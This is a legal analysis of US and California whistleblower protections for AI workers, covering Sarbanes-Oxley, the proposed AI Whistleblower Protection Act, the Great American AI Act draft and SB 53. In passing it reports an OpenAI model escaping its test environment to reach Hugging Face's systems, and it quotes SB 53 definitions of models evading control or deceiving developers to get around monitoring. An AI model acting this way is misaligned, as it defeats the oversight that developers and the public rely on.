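# Covered violations and reporting channels in AI whistleblower laws

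## What does a whistleblower law protect, and why do its definitions matter?

A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Few such laws cover every report. A typical one lists the wrongdoing or danger that a report must concern (the covered violations) and the people or bodies a worker can safely report to (the protected recipients). A worker fired for a report that falls outside either list has no claim under that law, even if the report was true. Much of the argument about protecting people who work on artificial intelligence is about what belongs on those lists.

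The lists matter because most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, meaning their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or some rule of law forbids the particular reason. Whistleblower statutes are exceptions to that rule, but Congress has never enacted a general one for private industry. Despite its name, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

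*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, describes the current patchwork of whistleblower laws. Some federal statutes cover a single industry, such as railroads or food manufacturing, and others cover a single subject, such as complaints about workplace safety. State statutes fill part of the gap. The most important for AI is California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, because most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered there.

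Where no statute applies, a dismissed worker may still have a public-policy claim, which judges created. It typically lets an employee sue over a firing that violates a clearly established public policy, and firing someone for reporting a crime or a threat to public safety often qualifies. The rules vary by state, and LawAI warns that even a worker with a lawyer will often struggle to predict how a court would rule. This uncertainty is a serious defect in a protection meant to encourage people to speak, because they need to know whether they are protected before they report.

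Enron shows what the default rule permits. The energy company's lawyers advised its officials that the law generally did not prohibit them from trying to quiet whistleblowers, according to the Supreme Court in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014, reproduced by Justia). Congress responded with the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That section is a useful example because many other federal statutes share its design and it already covers some AI workers. Two whistleblower lawyers, Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that it may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products if their disclosures involve securities or shareholder fraud.

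### The parts of a claim

A retaliation claim has six parts. *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints, contains statutory text with an example of nearly every part.

1. Who reports. The Act protects employees. It binds publicly traded companies, subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's accounts, credit-rating agencies, and the contractors and agents of all of these.
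2. What the report concerns. The covered violations are mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets), and breaches of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.
3. Who receives it. The protected recipients are federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, the worker's supervisor, and anyone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct.
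4. What the worker believed. The employee must "reasonably believe" that the conduct is one of the listed violations.
5. What the employer did. Retaliation includes firing, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of employment.
6. Whether the report contributed to it. The employer must have known about the report, and the report must have been a "contributing factor" in the punishment.

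A reasonable-belief standard protects a worker who turns out to be wrong. Courts usually ask whether the worker actually held the belief and whether a reasonable person with the same training and information could have held it. An accountant who reports a fraud in good faith, on decent evidence, keeps her protection even if the investigation later clears the company. But the belief must still be about a violation the law covers. If the law covers only securities fraud, a reasonable belief that a product is dangerous is not enough by itself.

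A worker whose case has all six parts files a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision after another 180 days. A worker who wins is reinstated and receives back pay with interest and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

### One truthful memo, sent twice

Suppose an engineer at a publicly traded AI company finds in testing that a new model gives effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. She sends an accurate memo about it to the SEC. The SEC is a protected recipient under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a dangerous product is not a covered violation. Unless she has grounds to think that the company is also deceiving investors, the company can fire her over the memo without breaking the Act.

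Suppose the company lets the matter rest. Some months later its chief executive assures shareholders that the model passed every safety test. The old memo is now evidence of what the engineer could reasonably take for shareholder fraud, and she sends it again, this time to her state's attorney general. The subject now fits. The recipient does not, because the Act's list of agencies includes only federal ones, and so she is again outside its protection. Had she sent the second copy to the SEC, or simply handed it to her supervisor, she would have had a claim. (Other laws might rescue her: Section 1102.5 covers reports to state officials, though not reports of danger where nobody has broken a law.)

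Courts hold workers to these lists. Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about possible securities violations and lost his job. He sued under the whistleblower section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law. According to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), all nine justices agreed that the section does not cover anyone who has not reported to the SEC. The government had supported Somers, and his side argued that this reading would remove much of the law's protection. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied, in a passage that Courthouse News quotes, that courts could not dispense with the condition "tell the SEC" because Congress had imposed it. Although Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank deal with much the same misconduct, only Sarbanes-Oxley counts a report to a supervisor.

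### When a report is a "contributing factor"

Employers seldom write down that they fired someone for reporting, so a law's protection depends a good deal on how much the worker has to prove about the reason. The leading case concerns Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him in February 2012, a few months after giving him a very strong performance review. The firm attributed the firing to difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London.

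The trial judge told the jury that Murray had to prove four things by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each was more likely than not: that he had made a protected report, that UBS knew of it, that UBS had fired him, and that the report was a contributing factor in the firing. If he did, UBS could escape liability only by proving with clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired him anyway. Murray won about $900,000.

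UBS argued on appeal that Murray should also have had to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning hostility toward him. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employer who moves a whistleblower out because he might be happier elsewhere still violates the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if his report was part of the reason. UBS had raised the case of a report that drives away a client and leaves the whistleblower with no work. The Court answered that the employer will win if it would also have dismissed an identical employee whose client had left for another reason.

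That did not settle what "contributing" means. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, found this definition too loose and threw out the verdict, over one judge's dissent. The majority held that a report must actually help cause the dismissal. For example, if a company consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower, the report has affected how the dismissal came about but may have played no part in the decision to fire them.

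In his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), Murray counted eight circuits that use the looser definition. The justices declined to hear the case on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The Second Circuit majority cited a railroad case from the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, as one that uses the looser wording. A worker in San Francisco who sues under one of these federal statutes may therefore have a somewhat easier time than one in New York.

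### How the question reached AI companies

AI whistleblowing became a national issue in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign. According to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he risked losing nearly $2 million.

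Within days, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not canceled any vested equity, would not do so, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have (quoted in Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). The apology did not change the law, and Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that any other AI developer could still propose similarly broad terms.

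On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they argued, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They considered existing whistleblower laws little help because these laws focus on illegal acts, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

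This complaint is about the list of covered violations, and it was largely right about American law in mid-2024. The engineer's first memo fails for this reason. California has since begun to regulate some catastrophic AI risks through SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models, which has narrowed the gap there.

Hilton and colleagues also wanted staff to have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They asked that staff be free to raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They accepted that staff should take concerns involving confidential information to the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, staff would remain free to go straight to the public. Companies were also not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other processes had failed.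 The group presented these requests as four commitments for the companies to make voluntarily. Legislation came later, with SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

### Contracts that forbid reporting

Even a law with well-drafted lists of covered violations and reporting channels does little for workers who believe they have signed away the right to use it. American law generally lets competent adults give up rights by contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued.

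A ban on contractual waivers solves part of this problem. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker's rights and remedies "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", and an agreement signed in advance cannot force the dispute into private arbitration. A company can still ask its staff to sign a sweeping clause, but the clause will not defeat a retaliation claim under the Act. The AWPA has a very similar ban.

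Employees who disclose a trade secret can be sued or even prosecuted, even if they never signed a contract. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given them immunity when they disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

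Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, think a waiver ban helps a person who has already spoken out and is fighting the company, but does much less for a researcher who is still deciding whether to report. They cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, as evidence that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

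The SEC's Rule 21F-17 applies earlier, making it a violation to impose a silencing agreement even if the company never enforces it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. OpenAI whistleblowers invoked the rule that summer, complaining that the company's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC (Whistleblower Network News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*). Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AWPA, wrote to Altman about the matter, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so an agreement that let staff talk freely about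 a dangerous model to the SEC, but to no other agency, could comply with it.

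## What would the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give people who work with AI a federal retaliation claim. It would protect disclosures to mostly the same recipients as Sarbanes-Oxley, but would cover a much wider range of violations. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The same day, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Republican and a Democrat from California, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which has the same operative text. The sponsors blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging AI workers from making disclosures to the federal government, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley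 introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

The bill would only forbid retaliation. It would not create an AI regulator, require companies to set up a reporting channel, or oblige anyone to act on a report.

### What a report could concern

The Act would cover reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities." An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger from AI. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain a state-of-the-art AI system. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that what they are reporting fits one of these definitions.

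The bill would cover any breach of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI, whether or not the law mentions AI. For example, a loan officer could report that her bank's credit-scoring model breaks federal discrimination law. Read literally, "committed during" requires only that the two happen at the same time, so it would cover tax fraud at a company that happened to be training a model. A judge might well require a closer connection. A breach of state law does not count on its own, even if the state law is about AI.

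The danger clause is probably more valuable to people who build the most advanced models, because few of the risks that worry them are illegal under federal law. The clause covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act, the law for government employees, already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger".

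The AWPA would protect the first memo to the SEC by the engineer from the earlier example, which was about biological weapons and fell outside Sarbanes-Oxley. The SEC is a regulatory agency, and she could reasonably see the model's release as a failure to respond appropriately. Her protection would be less secure if she wrote before the company had decided what to do, because the clause covers failures to respond to dangers rather than dangers themselves.

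The security provision mainly concerns the theft of AI models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An employee who notices that too many people can download the weights could report it without showing that anyone has tried to steal them, because the provision covers any lapse that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire the technology. The person need not be foreign, and the phrase "other means" presumably includes an accidental leak.

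However, the provision covers only systems whose performance, complexity or autonomy matches the state of the art when the lapse occurs. Because that standard moves quickly, a model that was among the best a year ago may no longer qualify, though a stolen copy would be just as dangerous as before. The provision also covers systems rather than knowledge, so a leak of research notes on how to train a better model may fall outside it.

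It also doesn't fit a model that escapes by itself. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had acquired the model, so an employee who foresaw this would have had to rely mainly on the danger clause.

### Which technology and which employers

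The bill's definition of AI is very broad. A technology qualifies if it fits any one of five overlapping descriptions. One description covers techniques, such as machine learning, that "approximate a cognitive task", so it includes spam filters as well as chatbots. Grassley's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, presents the bill as a merger of existing AI and whistleblower laws, and the five descriptions come almost unchanged from a 2018 defense law.

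The bill has an exception for any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", with word processors and map navigation as examples. Congress used the same words in a 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI, presumably so that agencies would not have to catalogue every office program. Their effect is harder to predict in a law about retaliation.

The exception may matter less than it seems, because it narrows the term "artificial system", which appears in four of the five descriptions of AI but not in the one that covers techniques such as machine learning. An engineer who reports that the AI in a navigation app sends drivers onto flooded roads could therefore argue that machine learning is AI wherever it runs. The exception more clearly affects security reports, because only an "artificial system" can be the state-of-the-art technology at risk.

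A court would probably not exclude chatbots, even though they are now common commercial products, because AI is nearly the whole product rather than a component of something else. A court would be more likely to exclude an AI assistant inside an office suite.

The definition of employer is almost as broad. It includes any person or company in or affecting commerce that pays someone for work. The employer can be any size and need not develop AI or sell shares to the public. A hospital that uses a diagnostic model would qualify, and so would a start-up with two employees. The bill protects employees and independent contractors, both current and former.

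The bill's payment requirement would exclude unpaid safety testers. Sayidali and colleagues note that AI companies depend on outsiders for much of their safety testing, including unpaid academics and "red-teamers", who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company can cut off an unpaid tester's access to the model after an unwelcome finding, and the tester would have no claim under the bill.

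People who work for an AI developer through an outsourcing firm may also be only partly protected. The firm that pays them is their employer and cannot retaliate. The developer pays the firm rather than the worker, so it may fall outside the Act's definition of employer. Because internal reports must go to someone at the worker's own employer, an outsourced tester's warning to the developer's safety team might not be protected.

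### Who could receive a report

The protected recipients are:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General"
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency"
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor at the worker's own employer
- anyone else working for the employer who, as the worker reasonably believes, has authority to investigate, discover or stop the misconduct, or to address it in some other way

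The bill also protects workers who start, testify in or assist an investigation or case brought by an agency, the Justice Department or Congress on the same subjects.

The United States has no general AI regulator, so it is hard to know who "the appropriate regulatory official" would be. This should rarely matter, because the second item covers any regulatory or law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether that includes state agencies, because the item does not contain the word "federal".

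The bill would not protect disclosures to the press or the public. If an engineer reported a danger to her supervisor and a federal agency, got nowhere, and then went to a newspaper, the company could not punish her for the first two reports, but the bill would not stop it from firing her over the newspaper story. The 2024 open letter called for broader protection.

The bill also does not protect reports to other companies. In the Hugging Face case, it would have protected an employee who foresaw the breakout and told the FBI, but not one who called Hugging Face, whose systems were at risk. Even reports to the employee's own board may not be covered, because an outside director has the power to act but may not count as someone "working for the employer".

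A report must also be a "lawful act", as under Sarbanes-Oxley, which could leave some warnings that contain trade secrets unprotected. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not help an engineer who gives an agency test results that are trade secrets to warn of a danger that breaks no law. Her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the AWPA therefore does not protect it. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the purpose of the danger clause, but Congress could settle the question by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

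### Enforcement and remedies

Much as under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker would first complain to the Labor Department, then could sue in federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The main difference is that a worker who won would receive double her lost pay, on top of reinstatement, compensation for other losses and her legal costs. The deadlines could mislead workers, because the bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit in some cases, but only someone who has already complained to the department can sue. For complaints, the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allow 90 days from the retaliation, half the time Sarbanes-Oxley allows.

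The aviation law also supplies the "contributing factor" test, which favors workers. But the bill applies that law's burdens of proof only to complaints before the Labor Department. It lacks the sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that extends them to lawsuits. In court, a company could argue that the worker must meet a harder standard and prove that it would have kept her if she had stayed silent. The omission looks accidental, and Congress could fix it by adding one sentence.

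It is also uncertain whether the bill would protect a worker's shares. Sayidali and colleagues explain that equity makes up a large part of pay at many leading AI companies, and staff can often sell it only when the company arranges a sale. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so a court could treat cancelling a former employee's shares as retaliation, or it could decide that the value of shares in a private company is too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation, which would have made the law clear in a case like Kokotajlo's.

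### The amendment to the defense bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed adding whistleblower protections for AI workers to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorizes military programs. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, which makes it attractive to lawmakers whose proposals might never get a vote alone. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2027, S. 4784, went to the full Senate on June 15, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784*.

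The AWPA's U.S. Senate text of May 2025 includes current and former independent contractors in its definition of a covered individual, and it provides for reinstatement and double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in the AWPA, but they are mistaken that the amendment improves on it by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. The amendment's advantage is procedural, because it could reach a vote as part of a bill that Congress is very likely to pass.

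However, filing an amendment is easy. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 contains dozens of proposed additions to S. 4784, on subjects from quantum sensors to a limestone quarry in Colorado. Each is marked "ordered to lie on the table", which means that a senator may call it up later, but not that the Senate has considered it.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would regulate the developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The whistleblower rules in Section 113 match the AWPA almost word for word on recipients, contractors, remedies and waivers. The covered violations are narrower, although Obernolte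 had introduced the House version of the AWPA.

| Subject | AWPA | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of federal law | "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI | "related to" the development, deployment or operation of AI |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered if the response was not appropriate | No clause of its own; a cross-reference may cover some |
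| Lapses that expose advanced AI to theft | Covered | Covered only if the lapse breaks federal law |
| Common commercial products | Partly excluded | No exclusion |

New federal duties would make up part of the difference. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks and the security of model weights. Breaking these rules would violate federal law, so employees would be protected if they reported it.

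The draft would protect the engineer with the biological-weapons memo if her company released the model in breach of its own framework. If the framework set a low standard and the company met it, she might have no protection, however dangerous the model was. She would also have a weaker case at a smaller developer, which would not need a framework.

The duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while section 113 has no expiry date. If the duties expired, workers would still have a right to report violations of federal law, but many of the rules most relevant to advanced AI would no longer be in force.

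One phrase in section 113 may restore part of the danger clause. Besides reports of AI violations, the section protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil-service code. Those paragraphs protect federal employees and cover disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a court held that the phrase protects private workers who make the same kinds of disclosures, they could report such dangers without having to show that the company had failed to respond. National security dangers would still not be covered. But a court could also hold that only a federal employee can make a disclosure "under" those paragraphs, in which case the phrase would add almost no protection for people at AI companies.

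The sponsors' summary supports the narrow reading, since it mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law", but it is not a reliable guide to the text. It describes the ban on retaliation as applying to AI companies, whereas the draft covers practically every employer in the country. The summary also implies that the violated law must be about AI. A drafter who wanted to protect reports of danger would do better to copy the AWPA's clause than to rely on the cross-reference.

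The draft also omits some obvious recipients. Section 113 does not list the licensed private auditors that large developers would have to hire and give access to staff and documents. An employee who answered an auditor's questions truthfully might have to argue that the auditor was "working for" her employer, even though the auditor's license depends on independence. Adding licensed auditors to the list would solve this.

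### Where the proposals stand

All three measures were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them on August 20, 2026, and Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them since.

The Great American AI Act has the most opponents. Obernolte and Trahan released it to gather comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

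Little of this opposition seems to be about whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that safety groups objected to preemption, while the technology trade group NetChoice objected to the audits and data sharing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the AWPA in 2025 and a year later ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. A whistleblower section in a comprehensive AI bill can therefore fail because of disputes over other parts of the bill.

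The defense bill avoids that problem, and Sayidali and colleagues think it gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. Senators were still filing amendments to the bill on July 13, according to the Congressional Record. The protections would become law by this route only if they were in the final text that both chambers approve.

The AWPA has made little progress in Congress. In March 2026, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on the legislative tracking site wtfvote.us, still listed the Senate bill's latest action as its May 2025 referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

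## What can an AI worker in California report, and to whom?

An AI worker in California can rely on two overlapping laws. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, also gives some employees of the largest AI developers the right to report certain extreme dangers that break no law, but to a shorter list of recipients.

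| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they can report | A violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule or regulation | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, and any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The state attorney general or a "federal authority" |
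| Recipients inside the company | Anyone with authority over the worker, or any employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Anyone with authority over the worker, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem |
| Required belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

### Reporting a violation under Section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 makes no distinction between federal and state law or between federal and state agencies. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, it applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for people who test AI models for a living, because an employer might otherwise argue that a damning test report was just routine work.

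According to the law firm Seyfarth, amendments and court decisions have extended the law to cover violations of local law and wrongdoing that involves only coworkers or third parties. An engineer at a cloud company who reports an AI developer's violation should therefore be protected from retaliation by her own employer. A subsection reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 1101* also bars employers from punishing someone for a report they made in a previous job. This helps AI researchers, who often move between a handful of companies.

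The main gap in Section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect an employee who reports a dangerous model unless she reasonably believes that someone has broken a statute or regulation. SB 53 narrows this gap by letting covered employees report some dangers even if they don't suspect a violation, and by creating new legal duties whose violation any employee can report.

### The companies and dangers in SB 53

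The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies only to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

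In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so the true number may have been higher, and newer models have probably raised it. A worker who wrongly thinks her employer is over the threshold may have no claim under SB 53, because the reasonable-belief standard applies to what she reports, not to what kind of company she works for.

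A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
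- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks of any scale, and may exclude a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents.

A covered employee doesn't have to prove any of these figures. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk. But she does need some basis for thinking that the harm could be that large, which is hard to judge for a technology with little track record. (Whether the threshold should be so high is a question for a later section.)

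A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it

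Deception by an AI model is the only kind of "critical safety incident" that can occur before anyone has suffered harm. The definition determines which events companies must report to the state and which employees can use SB 53's danger clause.

The Act defines both terms twice, once for the companies' transparency duties and once, more broadly, for whistleblowers. The whistleblower definitions cover a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models as well as its frontier models, and they include theft of model weights that damages only property. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a small model that the transparency rules don't cover.

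### How transparency duties become reportable violations

SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own precautions, and it sets no safety standard that models must meet. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must comply with that framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

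The Act also imposes these duties:

- **Model reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model. Large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Internal use.** Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.
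- **Incidents.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- **Honesty.** Frontier developers may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks that their frontier models pose, or about how they manage those risks. Large ones also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

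These duties are state law, so any employee can report a suspected breach under Section 1102.5. SB 53 confirms this in a clause that preserves the rights of employees who are not "covered employees". LawAI considers the increase in reportable safety problems the Act's major success. That seems right, because before SB 53, an employee who knew her company was ignoring its own safety policy would often have had no violation to report.

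An employee of a smaller frontier developer is protected when reporting that the company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, even though only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the transparency rules. Only the attorney general can seek those fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

Suppose the engineer who found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon works for a large frontier developer in California, and her chief executive tells shareholders that the model passed every safety test. California law now protects her if she sends her memo to the state attorney general, because she has good reason to think the statement is misleading. Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected that report. Before the chief executive spoke, she would have needed either to identify a promise in the framework that the company had broken or to be a covered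 employee. A colleague in sales who found the same test results would probably not be a covered employee, so the company could fire him for reporting them if the framework allowed the release and nobody had lied.

Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a developer has no duty to update its assessment when it discovers a new risk, or to act on the risk before harm occurs. Unless the developer's own framework promises more, an employee outside the covered group also has no violation to report when the developer does neither.

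When an incident occurs, the violation is the company's failure to report it rather than the incident itself. An employee who contacts the attorney general on the third day of the company's 15-day reporting period may therefore not be reporting a violation. LawAI suggests that companies have a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, since employees who don't know may report it themselves.

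Many near misses don't count as incidents. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face's systems would count only if it killed or injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the kind of deception the Act describes.

### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI explains that the phrase could be read to include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also mean only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, but a court may have to decide.

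Employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report. A frontier developer must notify its covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgment. An individual notice gives an employee some evidence that her employer considers her covered, and much better evidence than a poster at work does.

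Neither law protects independent contractors. LawAI notes that AI companies often use them for safety testing, and even for management roles. A contractor might still win by arguing that she was legally an employee, especially if she worked full-time for one company over a long period. California defines employees broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person, so Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors' practices comply too.

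Section 1102.5 should stop an outside testing company from punishing its employees for reporting an AI developer's violations. But neither law stops the developer from dropping the testing company. Ganz and Koch add that a developer can use a nondisclosure agreement to keep outside evaluators from disclosing a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has ignored their warnings.

### Which offices can receive which reports

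Companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but SB 53 does not protect her if she sends the same warning to the Office of Emergency Services. Section 1102.5 might protect her, since the office is a government agency, but only if she reasonably suspects a violation.

On its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites members of the public as well as developers to report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal. An employee could easily mistake this portal for the official place to send a warning about AI.

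The mismatch may be an accident of drafting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of the bill, in which companies would have reported incidents to the attorney general, who also receives employees' reports. The legislature later moved the companies' reports to the Office of Emergency Services without adding that office to the list of recipients for employees' reports. Adding it would be simple, and the office may end up reading employees' reports anyway, because SB 53 already allows the attorney general to pass them on to other state agencies.

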